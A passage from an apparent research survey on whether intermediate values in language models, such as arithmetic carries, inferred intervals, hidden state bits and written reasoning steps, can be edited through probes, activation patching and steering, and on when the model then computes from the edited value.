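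Later training also changed the written reasoning more than it changed the carries that probes could decode. On 100 two- and four-digit problems, the SFT and final checkpoints were both more accurate when given the final checkpoint's reasoning than when given the SFT checkpoint's. The SFT checkpoint scored 96% with the final checkpoint's reasoning and 89% with its own, while the final checkpoint scored 95% with its own and 91% with the SFT checkpoint's. Both scored 98–99% when they answered these easy problems directly. When Dalton interrupted the reasoning and demanded an answer, accuracy was often high at the start, fell sharply in the middle and recovered near the end, perhaps because a half-finished calculation leads the model to give a partial result.

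In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens directions at each token while a model worked on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Performance fell much less when the model could write out its steps, which suggests that the written steps held values the model would otherwise have kept internally.

### Quantities that a model holds but does not pass on

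A probe can also find a quantity at a place from which the model never sends it to the answer. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, showed this in small transformers trained on a single task. The model receives a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and has to give that digit of N written in base B:

y = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

For N = 347, B = 8 and D = 1, the steps would be 8¹ = 8, then 347 / 8 = 43.375, rounded down to 43, and then 43 mod 8 = 3. Three ten-layer models answered 99.83% of new problems correctly on average.

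Probes found every step of this formula. At the token for D, they recovered B^D almost perfectly and explained 96% of the variance in the quotient N / B^D. A linear formula using only N, B and D explained 50%, so the network had made the quotient easier to read. But the probes also recovered much of this information from untrained networks, so they can recover a quantity that a model hasn't learned to compute.

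Darade and Thorat then tested what the answer positions read from that token. They replaced the information passing from the token to those positions with information from another problem and left the rest of the run alone. If this route carried the quotient, the answer should change whenever the other problem had a different N, B or D.

| How the other problem differed | Original answer | Other problem's answer |
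|---|---|---|
| Only in N | 100% | 0% |
| Only in B | 100% | 0% |
| Only in D | 0% | 99.84% |

The answer positions took only D from this token, although the quotient was also available there. A search for the connections the model needed found mostly separate routes for N, B and D, which met at the answer positions. Keeping only about a fifth of the possible connections still gave 93.4% accuracy.

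Darade and Thorat leave open the possibility that the model carries out the division at the answer positions, which they did not analyze in detail. Even then, an experimenter who had trusted the probes would have edited the quotient in the wrong place, with no effect. The same could have happened with the carries in Olmo 3.

### How do language models add?

The model may also add without keeping a carry at all, and the main accounts of how models add predict different kinds of failure.

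Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits of an answer. Replacing one group's activity with its activity on another problem often changed the corresponding digit and left the others largely unchanged. For example, if the original problem is 412 + 135 = 547 and the other is 412 + 256 = 668, transferring the tens group's activity should give 567.

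Carries make this harder. If the other problem is 412 + 295 = 707, its tens column produces a 0 and a carry. Replacing only the written digit gives 507, while replacing the column's whole calculation, including the carry, gives 607. Dalton reports that patching these groups failed to adjust the carries properly, so control over one digit did not extend to the next step that depended on it.

On one account, a model adds by combining many rules that each cover a limited range of inputs. Darade and Thorat cite Nikankin and colleagues (2025), who call this a "bag of heuristics". Gurnee and colleagues describe one such rule, a feature that responds when both numbers lie in certain ranges, mostly 25 to 40 or 75 to 90, and promotes the corresponding approximate sums. If a model adds this way, the effect of a carry is built into many rules. Changing a few of them would make a new digit more likely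 without producing a complete new answer, which resembles the weak effect of patching in Olmo 3.

Olmo's errors also fit poorly with the idea that it works through the columns. Its checkpoints answered 97–100% of problems correctly when a carry ran through every column, but only 66–74% when the digits merely looked as if they would produce a long run of carries. Writing the units digit first, as people do on paper, lowered the final checkpoint's accuracy from 86% to 57%, although that order is unfamiliar to the model and the two orders were tested on different problems.

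The second account has separate paths for the size of the sum and for its last digit. Gurnee and colleagues also describe a feature that combines "ends in 5" with "close to 95" and promotes answers ending in 95. Suppose a model is adding 36 + 59 = 95 and an experimenter tries to make it treat 59 as 73. If the edit reaches both paths, the answer is 109. If it reaches only the last-digit path, the answer is 99, the number near 95 that ends in 9. If it reaches only the size path, the answer is 105, the number near 109 that ends in 5. A score that counts only complete successes would record both 99 and 105 as failures, even though the edit changed part of the calculation.

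The third account uses Fourier features. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, review studies that found periodic structure in how models represent numbers. In such a code, a number n has a position on one or more circles:

(cos(2πn / T), sin(2πn / T))

To add b, the model rotates the number's point on each circle by an angle of 2πb / T, where T is the circle's period. A circle with period 10 gives the last digit, and one with period 100 gives the last two. An edit from 21 to 31 should therefore leave the point on the period-10 circle in place and rotate the point on the period-100 circle by 36 degrees. A fixed steering vector cannot do this for every number, because the vector that moves 21 to 31 would push 71, on the opposite side of the period-100 circle, towards smaller numbers. Swapping in the activation the model naturally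 produces for the new number avoids this problem, because that activation has the right position on each circle.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, propose that models do track carries, but as a continuous quantity. They had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers and define the carry potential at a column as the weighted sum of the column totals to its right, ignoring carries between those columns:

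Φ = r_1 / 10 + r_2 / 100 + r_3 / 1000 + …

Here r_1 is the total of the next column to the right, r_2 is the total of the column after that, and so on. The carry is Φ rounded down. At the hundreds column of 348 + 257, Φ = 9/10 + 15/100 = 1.05, so the carry is 1. For 368 + 257, Φ = 11/10 + 15/100 = 1.25.

In the model's last layer, activations with the same column total formed a thread along which Φ rose smoothly. Mistakes were mostly in the gaps between one digit and the next, as if noise had pushed Φ past a whole number. If this is right, the strength of an edit has to suit the problem. A small push that would remove the carry from 348 + 257 would leave 368 + 257 unchanged. A swap between two average positions, like the one along Olmo's probe direction, would often move the activation by the wrong amount.

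Wen and colleagues also used the decoded column totals and carry potentials to detect and correct wrong digits while the model was answering. The correct information was therefore often still present when the model chose the wrong digit. They read the carry potentials for this without changing them.

Better training methods may make carry edits easier to find. With DAS, the experimenter must write out an algorithm and compute the expected answer for every training pair. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) introduces a method that requires only a list of possible answers and a rule for choosing between them. For the carry in 27 + 15, the list would contain 42 and 32, the sums with and without the carry. The method learns a subspace that, when exchanged, shifts the model's probabilities as the rule requires. In the arithmetic experiments, it also penalised edits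 that moved probability to answers outside the list, which discourages edits that merely damage the calculation. Across the benchmark used in the paper, it performed about as well as supervised alignment with the same amount of data and training.

### 21, 42 and 49 within one run

Results that pass between operations have been easier to edit than carries. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which it answered correctly without writing any steps. At the last token of the prompt, the Jacobian lens showed the intermediate values in the order the calculation requires. The number 21 reached first place about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 at about 79%, and 49 only in the final layers.

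They then tested whether the model used these values at those depths. To change 21 to another number v, they averaged the activations over many prompts in which the sum in brackets was v, and subtracted the average over prompts in which it was 21. They added this difference to the activations at one layer and checked whether the answer implied by v overtook 49. The swap worked at about 71% of the model's depth and had no effect in earlier or later layers. The same method changed 42 at about 79%, and 49 only near the end.

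The experimenter can therefore edit each value in only a narrow range of layers. The test doesn't depend on the lens being correct, because the added directions came from averaged activations.

Gurnee and colleagues used lens swaps on the same problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5, at every token position across the upper half of the layers:

| Concept replaced | Replacement | Answer implied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
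| 21 | 63 | 133 | Became the top answer |
| 42 | 63 | 70 | Became the top answer |
| "doubled" | "tripled" | 70 | Became the top answer |
| 4 or 17 | Another number | Depends on the number | Almost no effect |
| 7 | Another number | Depends on the number | More likely, but 49 stayed on top |

The first two rows show different answers after the same number was inserted. When 63 replaced the sum, the model doubled it and added 7, but when 63 replaced the product, the model only added 7. An edit that just favoured one answer could not produce both results. The first edit also had to carry through two later operations, a longer chain than in the two-hop questions. However, this evidence comes from a single calculation and does not include a success rate.

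The "doubled" row shows that an operation can be edited as well as a number. The lens never showed the 2, and the model seems to have combined "× 2" into a single concept of doubling before applying it. Similarly, an experimenter could change the result of the first addition but not its inputs. Swapping 4 and 17 had no effect, apparently because the addition took place outside the directions that the lens can identify.

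### Why did other number swaps fail?

These successes contrast with the 192-trial test in which the model applied different operations to a named concept. At normal strength, country swaps gave the target answer in 42 of 48 cases and number swaps in none. The number tasks involved only one operation, so a long chain cannot explain the failure. The model usually still gave the correct answer for the original number, so the swaps failed because they had too little effect, not because they damaged the calculation.

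Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations for the failed swaps. When the model calculates with small whole numbers, it may use a part of its activations that the lens doesn't describe, or it may use the part the lens describes but with directions that differ from those the lens assigns to number tokens. In either case, a swap along other directions might succeed. Some of the failed swaps worked when they were made stronger, so the lens directions probably matched the model's own at least in part.

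Another experiment, with larger numbers, had a different result. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model passages with lines of a fixed width and asked for the number of characters in a line. They replaced every number in the forties with the corresponding number in the sixties, and in one example the answer changed from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the answer changed from F to S, so a further step used the edited count. Answers to both questions reliably followed the swap across eleven passages.

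When the model was simply continuing a passage, the same swap did not change where it broke the line. The lens showed no numbers here, although the model still broke its lines at about the right width. The model must have tracked the width in some other form, so whether a number can be edited through the lens depends partly on how the model is using it.

How strongly a concept appears in the lens before the edit is a better guide to whether a lens swap will work than whether the concept was given in the prompt. Swaps worked for 21, 42 and the line width, which the model had worked out for itself, but not for 4 and 17, which were given in the prompt. However, the countries in the 192-trial test were also given in the prompt, and their swaps nearly always worked.

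### An interval between two dates

Arora and colleagues edited an inferred number without using the lens. Their prompts say that an event lasts from one date to another, for instance from 13 January to 13 March, and that this is as long as the time from 13 May to some other date. With the months as A, B and C, the model has to find the interval γ and then the answer D:

γ = B − A (mod 12)

D = C + γ (mod 12)

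Here γ is 2 and the answer is July. The interval is not in the prompt, so the model has to infer it. Llama 3.1 8B ranked the correct month first in 62% of cases and among its top three in 85%.

To isolate the interval, the researchers ran the model on every combination of months A, B and C. They averaged the last token's activations over all values of C, then subtracted the overall average and the separate contributions of A and B. The remainder depended on A and B jointly, and in the middle layers it was arranged by the difference between them. A similar calculation isolated the part that depended on all three months, which was arranged by the answer from about layer 18 of 32.

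Removing the joint A–B part lowered accuracy most at layers 15 to 17, while removing the three-way part lowered it from layer 18 onward. The model also contained well-organised representations of the differences between B and C and between C and A, which the task does not need. Removing those had almost no effect, so they are another example of structure that a model contains but does not use.

The steering test added the difference between the average vectors for two intervals:

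h ← h + (h̄_(γ+δ) − h̄_γ)

With δ = 4, the interval in the example changes from 2 months to 6 and the answer from July to November. If C were August, the same edit should change October to February, so the model must add the new interval to whichever month it is given. Steering the interval worked best at layers 15 to 17, and steering the answer worked from layer 18 onward. As with 21 and 42 in Claude, each value had its own range of layers. The researchers counted an edit as successful if the target month was among the model's top three, which is easier than making it the model's answer. A random guess would succeed a quarter of the time.

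The representation of the answer also depended on that of the interval. When Arora and colleagues removed the joint A–B part at layer 15, the three-way part did not form later. Steering the month prompts with interval vectors taken from prompts about clock times had much the same effect as steering them with the months' own vectors. The later addition could therefore use an interval from a different kind of calculation.

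## When does a model go on computing from an edited value?

After the edits to 21 and to the interval between two dates, the model had at most two operations left to perform. State-tracking tasks allow longer chains. In these tasks, the model reads a series of changes to a situation, such as moves in a board game, and must work out the result. The experimenter can compute the correct state after every step, with or without an edit.

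### A state with a visible part and a hidden bit

In the task Shih and colleagues designed, a state consists of three bits. Two are visible, and each move flips one of them. The visible bits depend only on how often each has flipped, while the third bit, which is hidden, depends on the order of the moves. Flipping the first visible bit and then the second gives the same visible bits as flipping them in the reverse order, but the opposite hidden bit.

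The rule comes from group theory. Each new state is the product of the current move and the previous state:

s_t = m_t s_(t−1)

Shih and colleagues used two eight-element groups. In the quaternion group, Q8, the states are ±1, ±i, ±j and ±k. The visible bits give the symbol and the hidden bit gives the sign. Since ij = k but ji = −k, swapping i and j changes only the sign. The other group, D8, consists of the rotations and reflections of a square. Its visible bits behave the same way, but its hidden bit follows a different rule.

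They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on sequences of one to six moves, training it to write the state after every move before giving the final answer. Then they edited the model's internal representation of one written hidden bit and left the text as it was:

z̃ = z + Π_U(μ(s̃) − μ(s))

Here z is the residual stream at layer 12 of 28, at the token that states the current hidden bit. The average activation in the current state s is μ(s), and s̃ is the state with the same visible bits and the opposite hidden bit. Π_U projects the difference onto a 16-dimensional subspace U, which the researchers estimated from differences between average activations for the two hidden values. The edit therefore has rank 16.

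If the model uses the edited value, it should apply the next move m to s̃ instead of s. Register agreement, R, is the share of cases in which the next hidden bit ĥ matches this prediction. Counterfactual update selectivity, CUS, subtracts the share in which ĥ still matches the original state:

R = P(ĥ = h(m·s̃))

CUS = R − P(ĥ = h(m·s))

Agreement (R) was 0.80 in Q8 and 0.91 in D8. Because the hidden bit has only two values, CUS is 2R − 1, or about 0.60 and 0.83. After edits of the same rank in a random subspace, or in directions perpendicular to U, agreement was about 0.02 because the model nearly always kept the original next bit. If the main edit had only scrambled the model's output, agreement would have been close to 0.5.

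### Did the edit supply a state or an answer?

Because there are only two possible values, an edit could also score well by pushing the model towards one particular next bit. Two controls test for this.

In the move-swap control, the edited state stays the same but the next move changes to one that should produce the other hidden bit. The score is the share of outputs that fit the move the model was given, minus the share that fit the alternative. An edit that always favoured the same bit would score zero.

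The conflicting-continuation control replaces the averaged edit with an activation from a single real run. In that run the model was in state s̃, but its next move was different and led to the opposite next bit. All the moves are in the prompt, so the activation could already contain that run's next answer. If the patch carried that answer over, the patched model would give the wrong result. Instead, the patched model followed the next move in its own prompt in 80% of cases in Q8 and 90% in D8.

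| Measure | Qwen, Q8 | Qwen, D8 | Mistral, Q8 | Mistral, D8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register agreement | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Move-swap score | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Conflicting-continuation score | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

The results for Mistral-7B come from a repetition of the experiment with the same training procedure, and they are stronger on every measure.

The controls show that the edit acts before the model combines the state with the move, but they can't show which it changes, the state or the model's estimate of whether the move flips the hidden bit. Either change would look the same, because in both groups reversing the hidden bit before a move always reverses it afterwards, whichever move it is. Arithmetic offers a sharper test, since the effect of an edited sum depends on the multiplier that follows.

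The move-swap control also requires a known update rule. *Hidden APIs in Language Models* (Ma, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related test for cases where no rule is available. The test stores a model's internal state before choosing an operation to run on it, such as comparing, inverting or updating what the model has read. Two states count as equivalent if they lead to similar output probabilities across all these operations, whether or not their current answers match. In two models, one code shared by all operations described the states more compactly than separate codes did. Blocking the paths associated with the shared code removed 75% of a transplant's effect, compared with 15% for matched paths. The method correctly classified 14 of 16 small models whose structure was known.

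### Does the edit last?

In the tests described so far, Shih and colleagues supplied the correct written states up to the edit. They also let the Qwen models write their own states and kept only the runs that were correct up to the edited token (46% in Q8 and 77% in D8). The models then continued writing freely after the edit. The table gives the share of runs that followed the edited branch at each point. For the second to fourth states, Shih and colleagues report the difference between the edited and original branches, converted here to shares.

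| Point after the edit | Q8 | D8 |
|---|---|---|
| Next state | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Second state | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Third state | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Fourth state | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Final answer | 0.72 | 0.85 |

Q8 fell short of 0.70, the success threshold the researchers had set in advance for the next state. But control did not fade steadily in either group. If the model had a 10% chance of switching branches at every step, agreement would fall from 0.90 to about 0.70 by the fourth state, even allowing for runs that switch back. In D8, agreement was still 0.85 at that point. The results fit better with the idea that an edit can fail only when it is first written, though four steps are too few to rule out a small loss at each one.

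The written text probably explains much of this persistence. Once the model has used the edited bit, it writes the resulting state, and the following steps can read that state from the text. The edit has to override the original value only once, and the model never has to keep the edited value for several steps without writing it down. The result therefore applies to chains in which every intermediate value is written out, and provides little evidence about long chains within a single run.

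### One route or several

The edit left the printed token unchanged, and the prompt still contained every move, so the model could have read the original bit in an early layer or recomputed it from the moves. To find where the model read the bit instead, Shih and colleagues disabled 38 candidate components one at a time and measured how much CUS fell.

In Q8, a single attention connection at layer 22 accounted for nearly all of the effect. It carries information from the current hidden bit to the position where the model produces the next one. Disabling it reduced CUS by 94%, from 0.595 to 0.035, and restoring it brought back the full effect. Disabling any other candidate reduced CUS by at most 15%. The edit at layer 12 came early enough to change the information this connection carried.

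In D8, disabling the same connection removed only 24% of the effect. Disabling it together with three others, at layers 19, 23 and 25, removed 69% on average across ten samples of test items. Disabling random sets of four connections typically removed about a tenth as much. The rest of the D8 effect travels by routes that the researchers didn't identify.

Editing one dimension was enough for the full effect in Q8, and editing two was enough in D8. A quantity can occupy very few dimensions while the model uses it through several connections. An experimenter can change the stored value without finding those connections, but has to find all of them to block its use. The D8 result also shows a risk in choosing directions by how much activations vary along them. Editing only the direction with the most variation failed, and the edit worked only once it included the second direction.

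### Steering can reach the same answer differently

Shih and colleagues then asked whether ordinary steering also changes a state that the model computes from. They used function vectors, which Todd and colleagues developed to make a model perform a task without examples. The experimenter finds the attention heads that contribute most to the task, averages their outputs over prompts that demonstrate it, and adds the result to the residual stream.

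In Q8, a function vector produced the intended next state in 64% of new examples, not far below the 80% for the register edit. But the function vector's internal change was more than twice as large, and at most 13% of its squared length lay in the subspace that the register edit used. The comparison doesn't rule out that later layers convert this change into the same register.

The researchers examined steering more closely in two language tasks: changing verbs from present to past tense in Qwen2.5-7B, and translating English into Spanish in Llama 3.1 8B. Each prompt contained ten examples and a new word. In a shuffled version, the examples' answers were mismatched, so "dog" might appear with "gato" and "cat" with "perro". Every edit started from the shuffled prompt and was meant to restore the correct answer.

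The reference edit replaced the activation at the final token with the one from the correct prompt, at the chosen layer and every later one. The model then preferred the correct answer on all 64 test prompts. The table shows the effects of other edits as a percentage of the reference edit's average effect on the log-probability of the correct answer relative to an alternative.

| Edit at one layer | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
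|---|---|---|
| Replace the activation with the correct prompt's | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Add the function vector at its usual strength | 54% | 82% |
| Add the function vector at natural size | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Add another task's function vector, at the first vector's size | 67% | −3% |
| Add a random direction, at the same size | 18% | −32% |

In Qwen, the function vectors at their usual strength were 77 times as large as the typical distance between the model's activations on the shuffled and correct prompts. In Llama, they were 26 times as large. Steering worked only when it pushed the activation much further than a correct prompt would have. In Qwen, a vector for a different task worked at least as well, so a large effect on the right answer didn't show that the vector represented the right task.

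The steering effect also depended on the vector staying in place. Shih and colleagues added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. The task-specific effect disappeared unless they subtracted it late in the network, from about layer 22 onward in Qwen and layer 18 onward in Llama. The layers in between had apparently not turned the vector into a task state that could last without it.

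The one-layer replacement may have failed because it changed only the activation at the final token, so later layers could still read the shuffled examples at earlier positions. The correct prompt's activation may still be part of a real task state that is spread over several positions. The result is also limited to one task and one layer per model, both of which the researchers chose because steering worked there.

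### How far the register result extends

Shih and colleagues trained their models to produce the values that they later edited. They also made the same edit in the original Qwen model and in one fine-tuned on the same moves with only final answers. Agreement was at chance in both, although the hidden bit could be read perfectly at the edited token, where it is the printed text.

In Q8, the two comparison models probably couldn't perform the update in the first place, so these failures don't show that models without training on written states resist edits. Probes could barely find the next hidden bit anywhere in those two models (at most 54% accuracy, against 97% in the model trained to write states). Training on written states seems to have produced both the computation and a convenient place to edit it. All the models had about 7 billion parameters, and the task has only eight states.

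Other tasks show that a model can give the correct final state without computing the states before it. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of seven boxes, followed by instructions to add, remove or move objects, and asked what one box contained. In CodeLlama 13B, probes at the last token predicted whether an object was in that box with accuracy near 90%, but probes for which of the seven boxes held each mentioned object stayed below 30%. The model seemed to gather the relevant facts all at once when the question arrived, rather than work through the box's earlier contents in successive layers. There may therefore be no intermediate value, such as the contents of Box 1 after the third instruction, for an experimenter to edit.

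Tang and colleagues could still edit how the model handled individual instructions. An instruction to remove an object left a "remove tag" at the object's name, which made the model less likely to list that object in any box. The tag causes errors when a prompt says to remove the hat from Box 0 but the hat is in Box 3. CodeLlama wrongly left the hat out of Box 3 in 84% of such cases, and erasing the tag at a single layer corrected 66% of these errors. When the prompt removed an object and then put it in a new box, erasing the tag corrected only 24%, probably because the model also has to track which instruction came last.

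Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, found another alternative to step-by-step tracking. They trained small models, mostly with 160 million parameters, to follow a set of objects through up to 100 rearrangements. The models combined neighbouring rearrangements in groups that doubled in size from layer to layer. To find the order after eight rearrangements, they combine the effect of the first four with that of the last four. Changing the state after the fourth should therefore change the answer in a single further operation. Changing the state after the seventh should have no effect, because the answer doesn't depend on it. In such a model, the number of steps in the problem is a poor guide to how many operations an edit must pass through to reach the answer.

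Some of these models also computed the parity of a rearrangement separately. Parity is whether the rearrangement takes an odd or even number of two-object swaps. Patching the middle layers of these models could restore the rest of the original answer but leave the parity wrong, so a complete edit would have to change both parts.

### Changing where a model looks

Pretrained models compute from edited values in tasks where they store a reference to a fact and look the fact up later. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023) found that models mark an entity and its attribute with matching "binding IDs", and that editing these IDs can change which attribute the model associates with which entity.

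*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3 70B. In one story, two characters fill containers, the first with beer and the second with coffee. When asked what the second character believes is in the second container, the model answers "coffee". The researchers replaced the activation at the last token with the one from another story, where the answer was "tea" and tea was the first drink mentioned. When they did this at layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which is neither story's answer. The activation must have encoded something like "the first drink", which the model then looked up in the original story. From layer 56 onward, the same patch produced "tea", because by then the activation held the drink itself. Both effects were consistent across 80 pairs of stories.

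The lookup works only if a pointer at the position where the information is needed matches an address at the position that holds it. When a story also said whether one character could see the other, changing either the pointer or the address alone at layers 24 to 31 had no effect, while changing both worked. Editing only one would have seemed to show that the model didn't use this information.

*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) found a similar pointer after a change of state. Its prompts put a rabbit in Box R and a sock in Box S, then swap the contents. The four models tested appeared to keep the original pairs and apply the swap when the question asked about a box, rather than store an updated list. In Gemma 2 9B, patching where one group of attention heads attended raised the rabbit's score by 6.79 logits, making the old answer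 much more likely. When the donor prompt differed only in its objects, the same patch raised the donor object's score by just 0.26, so these heads carried a location rather than the object. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes three retrieval mechanisms that work together, only one of which relies on position, so some models may need a broader edit.

These edits change a computation that follows, but the chain after them is short, usually a single lookup.

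### When the model restores the original state

An early study of editable states, *Emergent World Representations* (2022), used a model trained on move sequences from Othello. Changing the model's internal record of the board changed which moves it predicted as legal. In one example, the researchers flipped a disc at the fifth layer, and the next layer flipped it back. The correction stopped only when they repeated the edit in later layers. A follow-up, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), achieved similar control by adding a simple direction, again editing multiple layers. The register edit needed only one layer, perhaps because Q8's main connection read the value directly from the edited position.

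An edit may also change what a model says about a state without changing what it does. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, studied agents that move files but must not touch locked ones. Editing only the statements about a lock in the agent's reasoning shifted its answer about whether the file was locked, but changed whether it moved the file in just one pair of test cases. Activation patching suggested that an edit could affect one without the other because the answer depended mostly on activations at the words of the question, while the action depended more on activations in the earlier history.

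In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) compared a state the model could reconstruct from the text with one it could not easily reconstruct. To test the second, they had models count long rows of identical items. They replaced the internal states of the last eight to twelve items with those from a row of a different length, then let the row continue. The models often continued counting from the new total, giving exactly the predicted answer in 10 of 13 cases for gpt-oss-20b, 9 of 20 for Gemma 4 26B and 7 of 18 for gpt-oss-120b.

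They made the same edit in Gemma after a series of object swaps. When the model answered immediately, the edit moved its answers towards the inserted state in 28–59% of questions, compared with 13–39% for a sham edit. When the model reasoned in writing first, it went back over the swaps in the prompt and undid the edit in 38 of 39 cases. The model that Shih and colleagues trained also had the full list of moves in its prompt, but it had been trained to continue from the last state it wrote.

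## Does changing a reasoning step change the answer?

Once a model has written down an intermediate value, it can use that value from the first layer onward when computing every later token. An edit to a written step should therefore carry forward more easily than an edit within a single forward pass. The edit only needs to change the next step, which the model then writes out to match, as in the models that Shih and colleagues trained to write out their states.

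A model can still give the same answer after a reasoning step is edited. It can recompute the step from the prompt, as Gemma did with a series of object swaps. It may also have computed its answer before it wrote the step, or the original value may appear elsewhere in the reasoning.

### Patching a written lookup

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane measured how often the answer changes to match an edited step, using chains of two to six lookups. Each prompt lists facts about invented names, so the model cannot know the answers from training. Suppose one fact is that Blim's tutor is Grunkum, and the question is who the neighbour of Blim's tutor is. The model has to write "Step 1: Grunkum", then look up Grunkum's neighbour and answer with that name.

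To edit step 1, the experimenters wrote a second prompt in which Blim's tutor is Tazzle, and let the model reason about it. They saved the residual stream at the tokens where the model wrote "Tazzle" and inserted it into the original run, at one layer, at the tokens where the model had written "Grunkum". The text stayed the same, and the model continued freely from there. The original prompt also names Tazzle's neighbour, so a model that uses the edited step should give that neighbour as its answer.

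There were 50 problems of each length. The experimenters used only runs in which the model answered correctly and followed the format, which left 224 of 250 for Qwen3-4B and 120 for Qwen3-1.7B. For the larger model, the results were:

| Intervention in Qwen3-4B | How often it gave the predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Patch the written step at layer 4 | 78.3% |
| Patch the written step at layer 8 | 76.9% |
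| Insert the same activations at a random place in the text | 8.9–12.5% |
| Patch the fact in the prompt and let the model write all its reasoning again | 83% |
| Patch after the model has given its answer | 0% |
| Patch in a name from another problem (the model answers with that name) | 1–15% |
| Rewrite the step in the text | 88.2% |

The test with a name from another problem checks whether a patch pushes its own content into the answer, which it rarely did. Patching the fact in the prompt was meant to show the highest success rate a patch could reach. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane report that patches to written steps reached about 96% of that rate, although their rounded figures give 93% for layer 8. Rewriting the text worked more often than patching the fact in the prompt, so that rate is not the upper limit for every kind of edit. At most 19% of the patches to written steps disrupted the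 answer.

The patches worked only in the early and middle layers. Their effect disappeared by layer 20 of 36 in Qwen3-4B and by layers 12 to 16 of 28 in Qwen3-1.7B. Information from a written step apparently reaches later tokens through attention in the lower half of the network, so a patch above that point changes activations that the rest of the computation no longer uses. In the lowest layers, a patch does little more than swap the word itself, which is why the main result comes from layer 8.

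### More hops, or more steps after the edit?

Qwen3-4B gave the target answer after 75–79% of patches at every chain length. For Qwen3-1.7B, the rate fell from 68.4% at two hops to 29.7% at six. These figures are averages over every edited position.

A short calculation shows how much this leaves open. Suppose an edit succeeds with probability w when no steps follow it, and each further step preserves it with probability p. The average over all positions in a chain of h hops is then

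(w / h)(1 + p + p² + … + p^(h−1))

With w = 0.91 and p = 0.5, this gives 68% at two hops and 30% at six, which matches the smaller model. The fit would be just as good if p applied to each step before the edit, because the number of steps before the edit and the number after it both range from 0 to h − 1. Long problems might also be harder to edit at every position. For Qwen3-4B, even a steady fall from 79% to 75% would imply a loss of only about 3% per step, unless the effects of the two depths partly cancelled.

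Some of the smaller model's decline has little to do with internal edits. Rewriting the step in the text produced 9 to 19 percentage points more target answers than patching did, so at six hops the text edit succeeded less than half the time, even though the new name was in the model's input. The model must often have returned to the original chain or made a mistake in the remaining lookups.

The experiment covers two small models from one family and a single kind of artificial problem. The task also makes a model more likely to rely on written steps, because chaining several lookups among unfamiliar names would be hard without writing them down.

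### Why text edits and patches disagree

Researchers usually test whether a model relies on its reasoning by editing the text and checking whether the answer changes. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane compared this test with patching on the same steps. In Qwen3-4B, 111 edits produced the target answer only when made in the text, and 14 only when made by patching. The gap was 20.2 percentage points at two hops and 6.6 at six. They conclude that text editing overstates how much the answer depends on the stated reasoning, and that its scores are best treated as upper bounds.

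The gap could also come from incomplete patches. A text edit changes the step at every layer, but a patch at layer 8 leaves the original name in the layers below, where later tokens can still read it. The experimenters also had to cut patches short when the two names had different numbers of tokens.

In another task, a text edit had less effect than a patch. In *Schrödinger’s CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B add pairs of three-digit numbers, with its reasoning in a fixed format. For 111 + 435, the reasoning reads "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546". Changing the second 511 to 611 should make the next result 641. Across five places in the reasoning, the model wrote the result that the edit implied only 39.3% of the time. Even when it only had to copy the final sum, it gave the original sum about half the time.

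The experimenters then edited the second addition by patching one layer at a time. The model mostly produced the edited result when the patch was between layers 5 and 19, and mostly kept the original result when it was in a lower or higher layer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the early layers check whether a number fits the rest of the reasoning, and that the model relies less on a number that does not. A patch in the middle layers would take effect after this check but before the model has determined its result. The model can also read the correct value in the edited text, where an intact 511 comes directly before the false 611. Under either explanation, a text-editing score isn't always an upper bound.

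When the model could continue freely after a text edit, it usually noticed. Kang and colleagues labelled 60 of its continuations by hand:

| What the model did after the edit | Share |
|---|---|
| Pointed out the error and corrected it | 73.3% |
| Carried the error through to a wrong final answer | 3.3% |
| Added an unnecessary step that made the error harmless | 10.0% |
| Reasoned with the error but gave the correct answer anyway | 13.3% |

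Using a language model to classify all 3,072 continuations gave fewer corrections (66.6%) and more errors carried through (11.7%). In an unedited run, the tested model might use 511 as written, but a visible error can make it compute the sum another way. An edit that doesn't change the answer is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use its written steps when they are left unedited.

### Steps the model needs and steps it can do without

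Whether a model uses a written step depends partly on whether it could reach the answer without it. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) studies problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", which the models solved almost perfectly when they wrote out their reasoning. Before Qwen2.5-7B began to write, probes at the best layer and position recovered the value of A in 17.9% of problems and B in 50.5%. During the written reasoning, probes recovered both almost every time. The pattern was similar in eight other models, so these models seem to work out most of the values as they write.

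Patching experiments supported this. The experimenters replaced the hidden states of one equation, across four layers, with those from a problem with different numbers. Patches to the written reasoning could change the final answer to the other problem's answer, while patches to the problem statement had little effect. Each result depended mainly on the equation the model was writing and the most recent earlier equation that contained the necessary information. For "B = 5", that earlier equation was the written "B = 2 + 3", and for "A = 1 + 5", it was "B = 5".

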